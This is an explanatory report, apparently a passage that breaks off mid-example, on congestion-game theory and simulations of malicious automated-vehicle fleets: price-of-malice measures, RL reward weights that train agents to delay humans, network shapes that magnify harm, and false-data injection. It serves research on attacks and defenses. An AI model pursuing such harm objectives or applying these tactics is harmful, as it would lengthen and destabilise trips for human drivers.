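# Malicious learning agents in shared traffic: how a minority trained to harm others changes network performance

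## How traffic games work and what makes an agent malicious

A congestion game is a mathematical model of agents that share limited resources, such as roads, each of which becomes slower as more agents use it. Transport researchers use these games to study route choice, the daily choice among several fixed routes from an origin to a destination. In the standard version, every driver wants to arrive as soon as possible. Recent work adds automated vehicles (AVs), in which software chooses the route or does the driving, and gives some of them the aim of delaying everyone else. In this report, an agent is malicious if it aims to maximise the delay or loss of others and gives no weight to its own delay.

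Malicious agents exploit a dependence between road users that exists on any busy road, with or without them.

### Congestion and selfish drivers

A driver who joins a busy road slows down the people behind. Each may lose only a few seconds, but there are many of them, and the driver who causes the delay does not bear it. The graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) therefore treats congestion as an externality, the economist's word for a loss that one person's decision imposes on others who had no say in it.

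The usual way to put numbers on the effect is a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads:

t = t0(1 + b(n/c)^p)

Here t is the time a vehicle takes to travel the road, t0 is the time on an empty road, n is the number of vehicles that want to use the road during the period under study, and c is the road's practical capacity over the same period. The number b sets how much longer the trip takes when traffic equals capacity, and p sets how steeply the time climbs after that. Engineers without local measurements commonly use b = 0.15 and p = 4. With these values, a trip takes 15 percent longer at capacity than on an empty road, and 3.4 times as long as on an empty road when the number of vehicles is twice the capacity. n can exceed c, and the excess represents vehicles waiting in a queue.

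An example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920 shows how selfish route choice can increase travel time. Two roads connect the same origin and destination. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Since the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, every selfish driver takes it, x becomes 1, and everybody travels for an hour. This is a user equilibrium, a state in which no driver can arrive sooner by changing only their own route.

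Now suppose somebody could assign the routes. With a fraction x on the narrow road, the average trip takes x² + (1 − x) hours, which is lowest at x = 1/2. Half the drivers still need an hour, the other half need 30 minutes, and the average is 3/4 hour. The assignment with the lowest total travel time is called the system optimum. The price of anarchy is the total travel time when everyone is selfish divided by the total travel time at the system optimum, here 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

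Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio can never exceed 4/3 in a network of any size if travel time rises linearly with traffic, as *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) recounts. The ratio can be higher when travel time rises more steeply. The bounds in Boyles and colleagues are about 1.63 when time grows with the square of traffic and 1.90 when it grows with the cube, and the same pattern gives about 2.15 for the fourth power used in the standard formula. These are worst cases, and real cities seem to stay well below them. The textbook cites analyses of Istanbul and Chicago in which total travel time at the user equilibrium was only a few percent above the optimum, and *When is selfish routing bad?* reports an estimated upper bound of between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore. Ordinary selfishness therefore already wastes some time, and any damage from malicious agents adds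 to that. Theorists measure the extra damage with a related ratio, the price of malice.

### Agents that learn

Human commuters find their routes by experience and habit, but in many of the experiments with AVs, the vehicles use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes it as a loop. The agent receives an observation, which is some information about the state of its surroundings, and takes an action. The environment changes in response and returns a reward, the score for that outcome. A learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy often starts random, and after many rounds it favours the actions that brought high rewards.

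This training loop works the same way whatever the reward measures. An agent rewarded for shortening its own trips learns a policy for short trips. If the reward instead rises when other people's trips get longer, the same algorithm teaches the agent to delay them.

*RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for experiments of this sort, in which one round of the loop is one day of commuting. Vehicles choose in order of departure, so an AV can observe which routes earlier vehicles have taken that day. Its action is to pick one route from a short list, and it keeps to that route until it arrives. A traffic simulation calculates every vehicle's travel time, and the software computes the AV's reward from those times. The simulated humans follow behavioural models from transport research, in which people tend to choose the route they expect to be best but differ in how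 they judge routes.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn in the same environment at once, which makes learning much harder. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If player A always plays rock, player B should learn to play paper. But A is learning too and will soon stop playing rock. What B learned is then wrong, although nothing B can observe about the game has changed. Researchers call this the moving target problem. On the road, a route that was quick yesterday may be slow today because other AVs also learned from yesterday's traffic to take it.

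The difficulty appears even in very small systems. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 vehicles choosing between two routes. A single learning AV among human drivers soon found the best route with every algorithm tested. When ten AVs learned at the same time, only two of the algorithms found the solution within 8,000 simulated days, and some algorithms failed with as few as four learners. All of these AVs were trying to shorten their own trips. Disorder among learning vehicles is therefore not evidence of malice, and an experiment on malicious agents needs to compare them with selfish agents trained in the same way.

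### Selfish, disruptive and malicious objectives

An example from Boyles and colleagues helps distinguish the objectives. In one hour, 7,000 drivers choose between two routes. The long route takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400 vehicles, while the short route takes 10 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 2,200. With the standard values of b and p, 3,376 drivers take the long route and 3,624 take the short one at user equilibrium, and both routes take 21 minutes.

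At that point a driver has no reason to prefer either route, but the choice matters a great deal to the others. By the formula, one more vehicle on the short route adds about 44 minutes to the others' total travel time, while one more on the long route adds about 4. The extra travel time a vehicle imposes on all others is its marginal cost. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, measure it directly in simulation by running the same day with and without a given AV and adding up the differences in everybody else's travel time.

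A selfish agent ignores its marginal cost and minimises its own delay, or its fleet's delay if it belongs to a fleet under common control. In the case above, a lone selfish vehicle will take either route when both take 21 minutes. Once the short route slows to 22 minutes, it switches to the other, even though it helped cause the slowdown.

A malicious agent chooses its route only by marginal cost, the delay it adds to other drivers' trips. It takes the short route and stays on it, even if the trip slows to 22 or 40 minutes, as long as staying delays others more than leaving would. It ignores its own delay, which can easily be larger than the delay it causes. In a simulation of a small Hungarian town, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) found in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* that malicious AVs lengthened their own trips by a far greater percentage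 than those of the human drivers they delayed.

A disruptive agent also maximises the delay of others but gives some weight to its own cost, so it eventually leaves the jam. *Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024), which studies a centrally controlled fleet, defines the disruptive strategy as delaying human drivers "at a bounded own cost". This is perhaps the easier of the two harmful objectives to imagine in practice. For instance, a company might want its customers to arrive ahead of everyone else and accept a small cost to achieve that. Experimenters switch between all of these objectives by changing a few weights in the reward.

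An agent's behaviour does not always reveal its objective. In Pigou's example, a selfish agent and a malicious one both take the narrow road. The selfish agent takes it because it is never slower than the other road, and the malicious agent takes it because it is the only road where its presence delays others.

Malice here is a property of the objective, which distinguishes it from other reasons a vehicle might hold up traffic. Hacking concerns who controls the vehicle. An intruder may pursue a malicious objective, but may also want money or data, and can do harm with fixed commands and no learning. A faulty vehicle, such as one with a failed sensor, makes errors that serve no objective, and it will stall on an empty road as readily as on a full one. A badly trained vehicle has an ordinary objective and a policy that fails to achieve it, like the AVs in the 22-vehicle experiment that had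 not found the better route after thousands of days. More training should correct that policy, which would benefit the vehicle's passengers and probably other drivers. More training tends to make a malicious agent more harmful, and if its victims change their habits, it can adapt its policy to the new ones. Telling these cases apart from the outside is a separate problem, and Akman and colleagues list the detection of malicious AV strategies among the questions their simulator might help answer.

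### How the harm reaches other drivers

A malicious vehicle harms others most directly by taking up road space. Every vehicle uses up capacity, but a malicious one does so where capacity is scarce, by joining a crowded route or braking in dense traffic.

This channel is weaker than the 44-minute figure suggests, because that figure assumes that the other drivers don't change routes. If malicious vehicles replace some of the 7,000 drivers and crowd onto the short route, selfish drivers leave it, usually until both routes take 21 minutes again and nobody is worse off than before. If there are enough malicious vehicles to keep the short route slower than that, the selfish drivers all take the long route, which is then emptier and quicker than before. With the total number of vehicles fixed, one of the two routes always takes 21 minutes or less, so drivers who know the current travel times and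 switch at once cannot end up worse off than at the user equilibrium.

Real drivers do not meet that standard, and real networks are more complicated than two separate roads. Where routes merge or cross, a queue on one can block the other, so drivers can no longer fully avoid the delay by switching. They also need time to notice that conditions on a route have changed. In a simple two-route system, lasting harm therefore depends as much on slow or mistaken reactions as on the space that malicious vehicles take up.

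An attacker can exploit those reactions through false-data injection, which means feeding wrong travel times into the information that drivers or routing software use. The theory of user equilibrium assumes that drivers know the travel times on the network. Boyles and colleagues defend this assumption for habitual commuters but not for places full of tourists. An attacker who corrupts this knowledge needs no vehicle on the road, because the misled drivers cause the congestion.

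A malicious agent can also do harm through the way other learners react, even when all the information they receive is true. People and software both adjust to past experience, so an agent that changes faster than they do can leave them adjusting to conditions that no longer exist. Jamróz and colleagues count this speed among the advantages of their simulated fleet, because it adapts instantly while the human drivers adapt slowly, so a malicious or disruptive strategy can keep the traffic from settling. If the victims are themselves learning agents, the damage may outlast the attack, because the policies they learned during the attack are suited to those conditions.

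Nearly all the evidence on these channels comes from theory and simulation. Many of the route-choice experiments use SUMO, an open-source program that simulates each vehicle individually, and others rely on the travel-time formula alone. Psarou and colleagues acknowledge that such models leave a lot out. Their simulated commuters leave at the same time every day for the same place, whereas real people change their plans or stay at home. Real traffic also has accidents and considerable random variation. A real network can offer as many as 10^40 feasible routes between two points, while a simulated driver typically chooses between two or three. It is hard to say whether these simplifications make the simulated effects too large or too small. Jamróz and colleagues argue that a fleet would have more to exploit in real cities because they are irregular, but their own simulated operator predicts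 perfectly, every morning, how many human drivers will take each route, which no real operator could do.

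## Malicious players in the theory of congestion games

From 2003 on, computer scientists added malicious players to congestion games and worked out how they change the equilibrium. Below, "honest" means any player who is not malicious, whether acting selfishly or under common coordination.

In some networks, malicious players do no more harm than selfish ones would, while in others a small number of them can double everybody's delay. In still others, their presence speeds up honest drivers.

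### How theorists measure the damage

*Equilibria for Networks with Malicious Users* (Karakostas and Viglas, 2003) presented an early model that divides a network's traffic between selfish users and malicious users, who route their share to cause as much damage as possible. The paper measures a form of the price of anarchy by comparing the total delay at equilibrium with the total delay if one authority coordinated all the selfish users. Malicious traffic is present in both cases, so the comparison does not show how much delay that traffic adds.

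The term "price of malice" comes from *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006), a paper about computer viruses. Its malicious players are "Byzantine", a computer science term for participants who may break the rules in any way. *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems* (Schmid, 2007) describes the game. Suppose 10,000 computers form a grid, protection costs 1 and an infection costs 100. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads to all the unprotected computers connected to it. In a connected group of 100 unprotected computers, each has a 1 percent chance of infection, so its expected loss is 1, the same as the cost of protection. Selfish owners therefore let unprotected groups grow only to about 100 computers. A malicious owner pretends to have installed the protection. If that computer sits between two groups of 100, it joins them, and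 the expected loss of each owner in those groups doubles without their knowing it.

Moscibroda and colleagues define the price of Byzantine anarchy as the selfish players' total cost in the worst equilibrium with malicious players present, divided by the lowest possible total cost without them. They then divide this ratio by the ordinary price of anarchy to get the price of malice, which measures the damage malicious players do.

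Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, object that both of these ratios are worst cases, and the worst case with malicious players may occur in a different network from the worst case without them. They instead compare the same network before and after a small part of its traffic turns malicious:

price of malice = limit of (D(ε) − D(0)) / (ε · D(0)) as ε approaches 0

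Here ε is the malicious share of the traffic and D(ε) is the average delay of the honest drivers, in the worst equilibrium if there are several. A price of malice of 9 means that honest drivers' average delay rises by about 9 percent when 1 percent of the traffic turns malicious. Total traffic stays the same, so the formula measures the effect of some drivers changing their objective, without any effect from extra vehicles.

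Two later papers define their own measures. Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, adapts the two-step ratio to players who are malicious only with some probability. Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009), in *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, assume that the honest traffic is coordinated. They call their measure the "cost of malice" to avoid giving the older term yet another meaning.

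| Work | What the measure compares | Value if malice does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moscibroda and colleagues | Worst-case inefficiency with a given number of malicious players, divided by worst-case inefficiency with none | 1 |
| Gairing | The same, for a given expected number of malicious players | 1 |
| Babaioff and colleagues | Percentage rise in honest delay for each percent of traffic that turns malicious, in one network | 0 |
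| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Average honest delay, divided by the average delay if all traffic were coordinated | 1 |

A price of malice of 1 therefore means no harm under the first definition, but under the third it means that every percent of malicious traffic adds one percent to honest drivers' travel time.

### Why traffic may never settle

An ordinary congestion game always has a pure equilibrium, in which every player sticks to one fixed choice. With even one malicious player, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with two identical roads, where the delay on each road is the square of its traffic. The honest drivers make up one unit of traffic and the malicious player controls another. The malicious player does the most harm by sending all its traffic down the road with more honest drivers. The honest drivers then prefer the other road, and the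 malicious player follows them there, so no fixed arrangement satisfies both.

An equilibrium does exist if the malicious player may randomise. Suppose it picks a road by tossing a fair coin every day, and the honest drivers split evenly. An honest driver then has a delay of 0.5² = 0.25 on days when the malicious traffic takes the other road and 1.5² = 2.25 on days when it takes the same road, which averages 1.25. If the malicious traffic also split evenly, the delay would be 1 every day. Unpredictability alone therefore makes honest trips 25 percent longer on average, because the drivers have to choose before they know which road the malicious traffic will take.

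This requires common control. In the model of Karakostas and Viglas, the malicious traffic consists of countless independent drivers. If each of them tossed a separate coin, about half would end up on each road and the delay would return to 1. Babaioff and colleagues proved that when delay rises linearly with traffic, or at a decreasing rate, a pure equilibrium always exists and one malicious controller can do no more harm than a crowd of independent malicious drivers. On real roads, though, delay rises at an increasing rate, so a coordinated fleet could probably do more harm than the same number of independent drivers.

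Gairing studies a finite number of players who do not know which of the others are malicious. Each player is malicious with some probability p and otherwise selfish. A malicious player tries to raise the expected delay of the selfish players. Everyone knows the probabilities and plans for both types.

An example with two drivers and three identical roads shows why a pure equilibrium may not exist. The delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. Driver A is always selfish, and driver B is malicious with probability p. The malicious type of B chooses the same road as A. The selfish type of B can occupy only one of the other two roads, so one road is always empty, and A can reduce the expected delay from at least 1 + p to 1 by moving there. The malicious type of B would then follow A.

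For identical roads that are open to everyone, with the same p for all drivers, Gairing found that a pure equilibrium exists if and only if p is at most 1/2 and either there are two roads or the number of drivers is a multiple of the number of roads. With two drivers and two roads, for instance, each driver takes a separate road if selfish and the other driver's road if malicious. A selfish driver has no reason to switch as long as the other driver is more likely to be selfish, and therefore on the other road, than malicious and on the same road. Once p exceeds 1/2, the selfish driver does better by switching.

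In less uniform games, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Gairing proved that the problem is NP-complete even when every player uses a single road, delays are linear and only one player might be malicious.

### When malice shortens delays

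Malicious players can also improve matters, an effect that Babaioff and colleagues call the "windfall of malice". Gairing's example has three drivers and six roads, and the delay on each road again equals the number of drivers on it. Each driver has a direct route over their own pair of roads. They can also take a three-road detour, using both of the next driver's roads and one of the remaining driver's, or a tour of all six roads, which no selfish driver wants.

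If all three drivers take their direct routes, nobody shares a road and each has a delay of 2. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to take their detours. Each driver then has one road alone and shares each of the other two with one other driver, for a delay of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A driver who alone switches back to the direct route shares the first road with one other driver and the second with two, for a delay of 2 + 3 = 5. Switching gains nothing, so all three can remain at a delay of 5.

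Now let each driver be malicious with probability p = 0.1. A malicious driver drives on all six roads, because that delays the others most. This adds 3 to the delay of anyone on a detour but 2 to the delay of anyone on a direct route, so the direct route becomes the better choice.

| Expected delay of a selfish driver | p = 0 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All selfish drivers on detours, and this driver stays | 5 | 5.4 |
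| The same, but this driver returns to the direct route | 5 | 5.1 |
| All selfish drivers on direct routes | 2 | 2.4 |

With the tie broken, the bad equilibrium disappears and the selfish drivers' delay falls from 5 to 2.4. In general the delay is 2 + 4p, so the worst equilibrium with malicious players is better than the worst one without them when p is below 3/4. As p approaches zero, the improvement approaches a factor of 5/2, which Gairing proved to be the largest possible when delays are linear.

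The result depends on comparing worst cases. If the three drivers were already on their direct routes, a 10 percent chance of malice would only raise their delay, from 2 to 2.4. A traffic authority could also remove the bad equilibrium without malicious drivers, for example with a tiny toll on the detours.

Babaioff and colleagues found a windfall that does not depend on choosing between equilibria. Their network builds on Braess's paradox, in which making a road slower can shorten everyone's trip. In the simplest version of the network, traffic takes a first road, then one of two middle branches, then a last road. The travel time on the first and last roads is half the amount of traffic on them, and the travel time on each branch equals the amount of traffic on it. Two bypasses each take a fixed time of 1. One replaces the first road and the middle section, and the other replaces the middle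 section and the last road.

With 1 unit of selfish traffic and no malice, everyone drives through the middle. The first road, the branch and the last road take 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. If 30 percent of the traffic turns malicious and travels over the first road, both branches in turn and the last road, the branches slow to 0.55 and some of the selfish drivers switch to the bypasses. This cuts the delay on the first and last roads to 0.45 each, so a selfish driver's trip through the middle takes 1.45, slightly less than before. The effect is small here but grows when delay rises more steeply with traffic. If delay rises with the d-th power of traffic, the price of malice in this network is −d/9.

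The malicious player in this example is short-sighted, as Babaioff and colleagues emphasise. It does the most damage it can to the honest drivers on their current routes and ignores how they will respond. A malicious player that anticipated the response could keep the honest drivers' delay at 1.5 by driving as the selfish drivers had done. So the windfall gives little reassurance about agents that learn from the results of their actions.

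In the virus game, fear of malicious players can improve the outcome. Schmid reports that if selfish owners don't know about the malicious ones, the price of malice is never below 1. If they know how many there are and guard against the worst case, more of them install protection, and the benefit can outweigh the damage from the attack. On the road, drivers might similarly avoid a crowded route because they expect trouble there. It isn't obvious that this would help, since they would add traffic to other roads.

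### How the shape of the network sets the damage

Chakrabarty and colleagues make the honest side as strong as possible by having one player coordinate all the honest traffic to minimise its total delay. A malicious player controls a share α of the traffic and tries to maximise that delay, so the game is zero-sum. The network consists of parallel roads between one origin and one destination, and the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic.

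In Pigou's two-road example from the previous section, only the narrow road slows with traffic, and the average trip takes 45 minutes when a coordinator routes everyone. Suppose a fifth of the drivers turn malicious and all take the narrow road. The coordinator then does best by sending half of the remaining drivers down each road. The narrow road carries 60 percent of the traffic and takes 36 minutes, and the honest drivers' average trip rises to 48 minutes, about 7 percent longer than before.

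Selfish drivers in the same position would also have taken the narrow road, and the malicious drivers in the example arrive sooner than the average honest driver. Chakrabarty and colleagues proved that in every network of parallel roads with linear delays, a malicious player can do no better than to route its traffic as a group of selfish drivers would. The coordinator can always keep the honest average no higher than it would be if everyone were selfish. The cost of malice is at most 1 + α/2, so a malicious share of 20 percent raises the honest average by at most 10 percent.

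These guarantees do not carry over to networks where one route can cross many others. Chakrabarty and colleagues show this by adding a single path to a set of parallel links. Suppose there are ten links, each with a delay equal to its traffic, and 1 unit of honest traffic. The honest drivers spread evenly, so each link carries 0.1 units and has a delay of 0.10. If 0.1 units of malicious traffic are added and must use the ordinary links, the total of 1.1 spreads over the ten links and the delay rises to 0.11. Concentrating on one link doesn't help the malicious player, because honest drivers would move away until all the links were equally slow again.

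Now suppose a path also runs through all ten links in sequence. The malicious traffic takes it and adds 0.1 to every link. Each link now carries 0.2, and the honest delay is 0.20. The same amount of malicious traffic has added ten times as much delay, and honest drivers cannot avoid the delay by switching links, since every link is equally affected. With a hundred links, the extra delay would be a hundred times as large as it would be without such a path. The malicious share alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on how many honest routes a single vehicle can obstruct on one trip.

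Babaioff and colleagues had already used a network of this kind to show that the price of malice can be large. If the network has m parallel links and a path that runs through all of them, the price is d(m − 1), where d is the percentage by which delay rises when traffic rises by 1 percent. For ten links with delay equal to traffic, d is 1 and the price is 9. Without the path through all the links, the price would be zero, because replacing some selfish traffic with malicious traffic would not change the total traffic on the links.

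The other factor, d, describes how steeply delay rises. Under the standard road formula, d is about 0.5 when traffic equals capacity and about 2.8 when traffic is twice capacity. Ten such roads with a path through all of them would have a price of malice of almost 5 at capacity and about 25 at twice capacity, so malicious traffic does much more harm at rush hour.

In the ten-link example, malicious vehicles on the long path spend 2.0 units of time on the road, ten times as long as the honest drivers. A malicious agent doesn't care about its own travel time, but a disruptive one might not choose this path. The calculation also assumes a steady flow, in which malicious vehicles are present on all ten links at the same time. In a short rush hour, the honest drivers on the tenth link might finish their trips before the first malicious vehicle got there. Real streets usually meet at junctions,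 so routes that interfere with several others are common, but few would interfere with as many as the path in the example.

Gairing's bounds lead to a similar conclusion for games with a finite number of players. If all players are equally likely to be malicious and delays are linear, the price of Byzantine anarchy is at least Δ + 2 and at most Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2, where Δ is the expected number of malicious players. It lies between 3 and 4 when Δ = 1, and between 13 and 16 when Δ = 11. The ordinary price of anarchy in these games is 2.5, which is higher than Pigou's 4/3 because each player is large enough to affect the delay noticeably. Dividing by 2.5 gives a price of malice between 1.2 and 1.6 when Δ = 1, and between 5.2 and 6.4 when Δ = 11.

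The worst case thus grows with the number of malicious players, even if they are a tiny share of the population. This is possible because the network used to prove the lower bound again has a route that covers every road, and all the malicious players take it. A handful of vehicles among thousands could not have such an effect on separate parallel roads.

The game between the coordinator and the malicious player has a pure equilibrium in any network with linear delays. Chakrabarty and colleagues left this question open. They suspected that general networks might have no such equilibrium, although they had no example. The result follows from a theorem that Babaioff and colleagues use for selfish drivers, which guarantees a pure equilibrium if, for each side, a blend of two routing plans is never worse than the average of the two. Linear delays satisfy this condition in any network, although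 they do not keep the damage small.

### Equilibrium and agents that are still learning

All of these results describe an equilibrium, in which drivers know the delays on every route, or at least the average delays, and have finished adjusting to one another. In Gairing's model, they also know how likely each of the others is to be malicious. Commuters encountering a malicious fleet for the first time would know none of this.

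Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, argue that equilibrium is an unrealistic assumption even without malice, because equilibria can be hard to compute and players with limited information have no general reason to reach one. They propose a weaker assumption based on regret. Over a given period, a commuter's regret is their average travel time minus the average that the best single route would have given. Simple learning algorithms can bring regret close to zero in the long run, whatever the other players do.

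Blum and colleagues made no assumptions about how malicious players behave. For one broad class of games, which includes some traffic routing, they proved that the outcome stays within a factor of 2 of the optimum, however many malicious players join. They also pointed out that in some other games, malicious players can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. Aaron Roth, one of the four, then studied routing separately in *The Price of Malice in Linear Congestion Games* (2008).

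Low regret is closer to what learning agents achieve, but it does not guarantee short trips. In the coin-tossing example, the honest drivers have no regret on average because neither road is better, but their trips take 25 percent longer than they otherwise would. A long-run average also does not show how bad the first weeks are. With typical algorithms, average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many days.

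The example of two drivers on three roads shows how much the learning process can matter. Suppose driver B is certain to be malicious. At equilibrium both drivers choose at random, so they meet on one day in three and A's average delay is 1.33. If A instead changes roads only after a day on which they met, and B always takes the road A used the day before, they meet every second day and A's average delay is 1.5. If B could see A's choice each morning before setting out, they would meet every day and the delay would be 2. The three cases differ only in how fast the drivers adapt and what information they have, and the equilibrium models leave out both.

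## A centrally controlled fleet choosing between two routes

*Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) describes a simulated fleet in which differences in speed and information are central. Every morning, 1,000 commuters cross a bottleneck by one of two routes. After 200 days, a single operator takes over some of the vehicles and from then on decides how many of them take each route.

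The fleet's operator uses a perfect forecast of the humans' choices to calculate how to split its own vehicles between the two routes to best serve its aim for that day. Unlike fleets trained by MARL, this fleet does not learn. The AVs drive exactly as humans do, so any harm comes from route choice alone.

### The routes and the commuters

Travel time on both routes follows the standard road formula with b = 1 and p = 2, where n is again the number of vehicles and c the capacity:

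t = t0(1 + (n/c)²)

Route A takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500. Route B takes 15 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 800. If all 1,000 drivers cared only about their own travel time, 755 would take A and both routes would take 16.4 minutes. At the system optimum, 597 take A and the average trip is 14.8 minutes.

The simulated commuters care about more than time. Each has an estimate of the travel time on each route and a fixed taste for each route, also expressed in minutes. On most mornings they subtract the taste from the estimate and take the route with the lower result. With a probability of 0.1 they pick a route at random instead. After the trip they update their estimate for the route they used:

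new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × today's travel time

The estimate for the other route does not change. These rules make people slow to adapt. Three trips close only about half the gap between an outdated estimate and the true travel time, and a driver who has started avoiding a route tries it again, by chance, on one day in twenty.

The drivers' tastes come from a bell-like distribution common in transport research, and by default they vary a lot. A quarter of the drivers would take A even if they expected it to be 5.5 minutes slower, and another quarter would do the same for B. By the model's formulas, about 664 commuters settle on A, which then takes 13.8 minutes, and 336 on B, which takes 17.6. The average trip takes 15.1 minutes, compared with 16.4 when drivers care only about time, because those who like B relieve the crowding on A.

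Jamróz and colleagues let the human drivers settle for 100 days and record the next 100. They then hand some vehicles to the fleet, allow another 100 days for adjustment, and record days 301 to 400.

### The fleet's objective

Each morning the operator minimises a weighted sum:

(fleet weight × total travel time of the fleet) + (human weight × total travel time of the humans)

| Aim | Fleet weight | Human weight |
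|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| Social | 1 | 1 |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 |

A negative weight on the humans' travel time means the operator prefers it to be long. With weights of 1 and −9, the disruptive operator will accept up to nine extra minutes of travel time for its own vehicles to add one minute to the humans' total. This limit is loose, and in the simulations the disruptive fleet mostly chose routes much as the malicious one did.

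### One day worked out by hand

The numbers in this example are illustrative, computed from the paper's formulas rather than taken from the simulation. Suppose the fleet has 200 vehicles, and the operator foresees that 600 humans will take route A and 200 will take route B.

A malicious operator sends all 200 of its vehicles by route A. Route A then carries 800 vehicles and takes 5 × (1 + 1.6²) = 17.8 minutes, while route B carries 200 and takes 15 × (1 + 0.25²) = 15.9 minutes. The human drivers average 17.3 minutes and the fleet 17.8. A selfish operator sends about 110 vehicles by A and the rest by B, so the fleet averages 15.9 minutes and the human drivers 15.6. An altruistic operator sends all 200 by B. Its vehicles take 18.75 minutes, but the human drivers average 13.8.

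Two of the paper's measures describe the whole system on such a day. The optimality gap is the average travel time of all vehicles minus the average at the system optimum. The equity gap is the standard deviation of all vehicles' travel times, which is zero when all trips take the same time.

| Fleet's aim | Fleet vehicles on A | Human average (min) | Fleet average (min) | Optimality gap (min) | Equity gap (min) |
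|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the 200 split as the humans do | 150 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Malicious or disruptive | 200 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Selfish | 110 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Altruistic or social | 0 | 13.8 | 18.75 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The equity gap is a poor indicator of malice. It is largest when the fleet is trying to help, because the system optimum requires some people to take a much slower route than others. The paper also calculates the gap separately for each day and averages it over 100 days, so it can't show whether the same people get the slower route every day or take turns.

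The malicious fleet sends all its vehicles down one route because each vehicle it adds to a route delays the humans there more than the last one did. The first fleet vehicle on A adds about 14 minutes to the total travel time of the 600 humans there, and the two-hundredth adds about 19. Each vehicle moved off B also saves the 200 humans on that route less time than the one before. The fleet therefore does the most harm when it all takes the same route. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games. Part I* (Jamróz and Kucharski, 2025) proves this for separate routes on which delay rises at an increasing rate. In experiments by Akman and colleagues on a network with more routes, malicious vehicles that learned their policies spread out more evenly.

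### Small fleets gain from malice

On the day in the example, the fleet loses almost two minutes per trip by being malicious rather than selfish. In the simulations, however, small fleets behaved much alike whether they were malicious or selfish. Both kinds travelled faster than the drivers they had replaced, while the remaining humans travelled more slowly.

The humans' route preferences explain this. In the example, three quarters of the humans take A, which makes the two routes about equally fast. The default commuters are less drawn to A, so it stays almost four minutes faster than B. Small selfish and malicious fleets then both take A, the selfish one because it is faster and the malicious one because most of the humans are there. According to the formulas, the two fleets make the same choice up to a fleet share of about 12 percent. Above that, the selfish fleet starts to send some vehicles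 by B to avoid slowing itself down.

Jamróz and colleagues present their results for malicious fleets in charts, but the formulas are enough to estimate the long-run averages. The estimates below assume that the humans have learned the true travel times. Before the fleet arrives, everyone averages 15.1 minutes.

| Malicious share | Human average (min) | Fleet average (min) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.3 | 14.2 |
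| 20% | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| 30% | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| 40% | 16.1 | 15.6 |

At a share of 10 percent, human drivers lose less than 2 percent of their time and the fleet gains about 6 percent. As in Pigou's example, an observer cannot tell from the choice of route whether the operator is selfish or malicious. At 30 percent the fleet no longer gains anything, and at 40 percent everyone is worse off than before, although the fleet is still faster than the humans.

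The paper expresses such comparisons as three ratios. "AV advantage" is the humans' average time divided by the fleet's, both after the change. The other two ratios start from the humans' average time before the change. Dividing that time by the fleet's average after the change shows the effect of joining the fleet, and dividing it by the humans' average after the change shows the effect of staying out. Values above 1 mean a benefit. For a malicious share of 20 percent, the ratios are about 1.07, 1.03 and 0.97, based on the estimates in the table. A further ratio uses perceived travel times, which include each driver's tastes, and was much the same as the one for actual times. Jamróz and colleagues repeated the main experiment ten times for selected shares and found the differences statistically significant (p < 0.001).

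Selfish fleets become less harmful as they grow. Once the fleet made up more than roughly 25 percent of traffic, human drivers were better off than before it arrived, and they gained more than the fleet did. A large selfish fleet is slowed by the congestion it causes, so it spreads its vehicles over both routes, which brings traffic closer to the system optimum. A malicious operator, by contrast, keeps crowding the route that most humans use.

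### Large fleets keep traffic from settling

When malicious or disruptive fleets were large, the simulated traffic oscillated and both groups' trips became longer. Travel times formed two clusters, one short and one long, with few trips in between.

For example, suppose a malicious fleet of 500 vehicles shares the same two routes with the 500 remaining humans. By the formulas, the fleet does more damage on A if about 263 or more of the humans are there, and more damage on B if fewer are.

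At first about two thirds of the humans are on A, so the operator sends all 500 vehicles there. A takes about 19 minutes and B about 16. Day by day, drivers on A raise their estimates of its travel time, and some of them switch to B. If the fleet stayed on A, the humans would settle with about 252 of them on A and nearly equal travel times on both routes. Before that happens, on the morning when the number of humans on A is about to drop below 263, the operator moves the whole fleet to B. The trip now takes 6 minutes on A and 28 on B.

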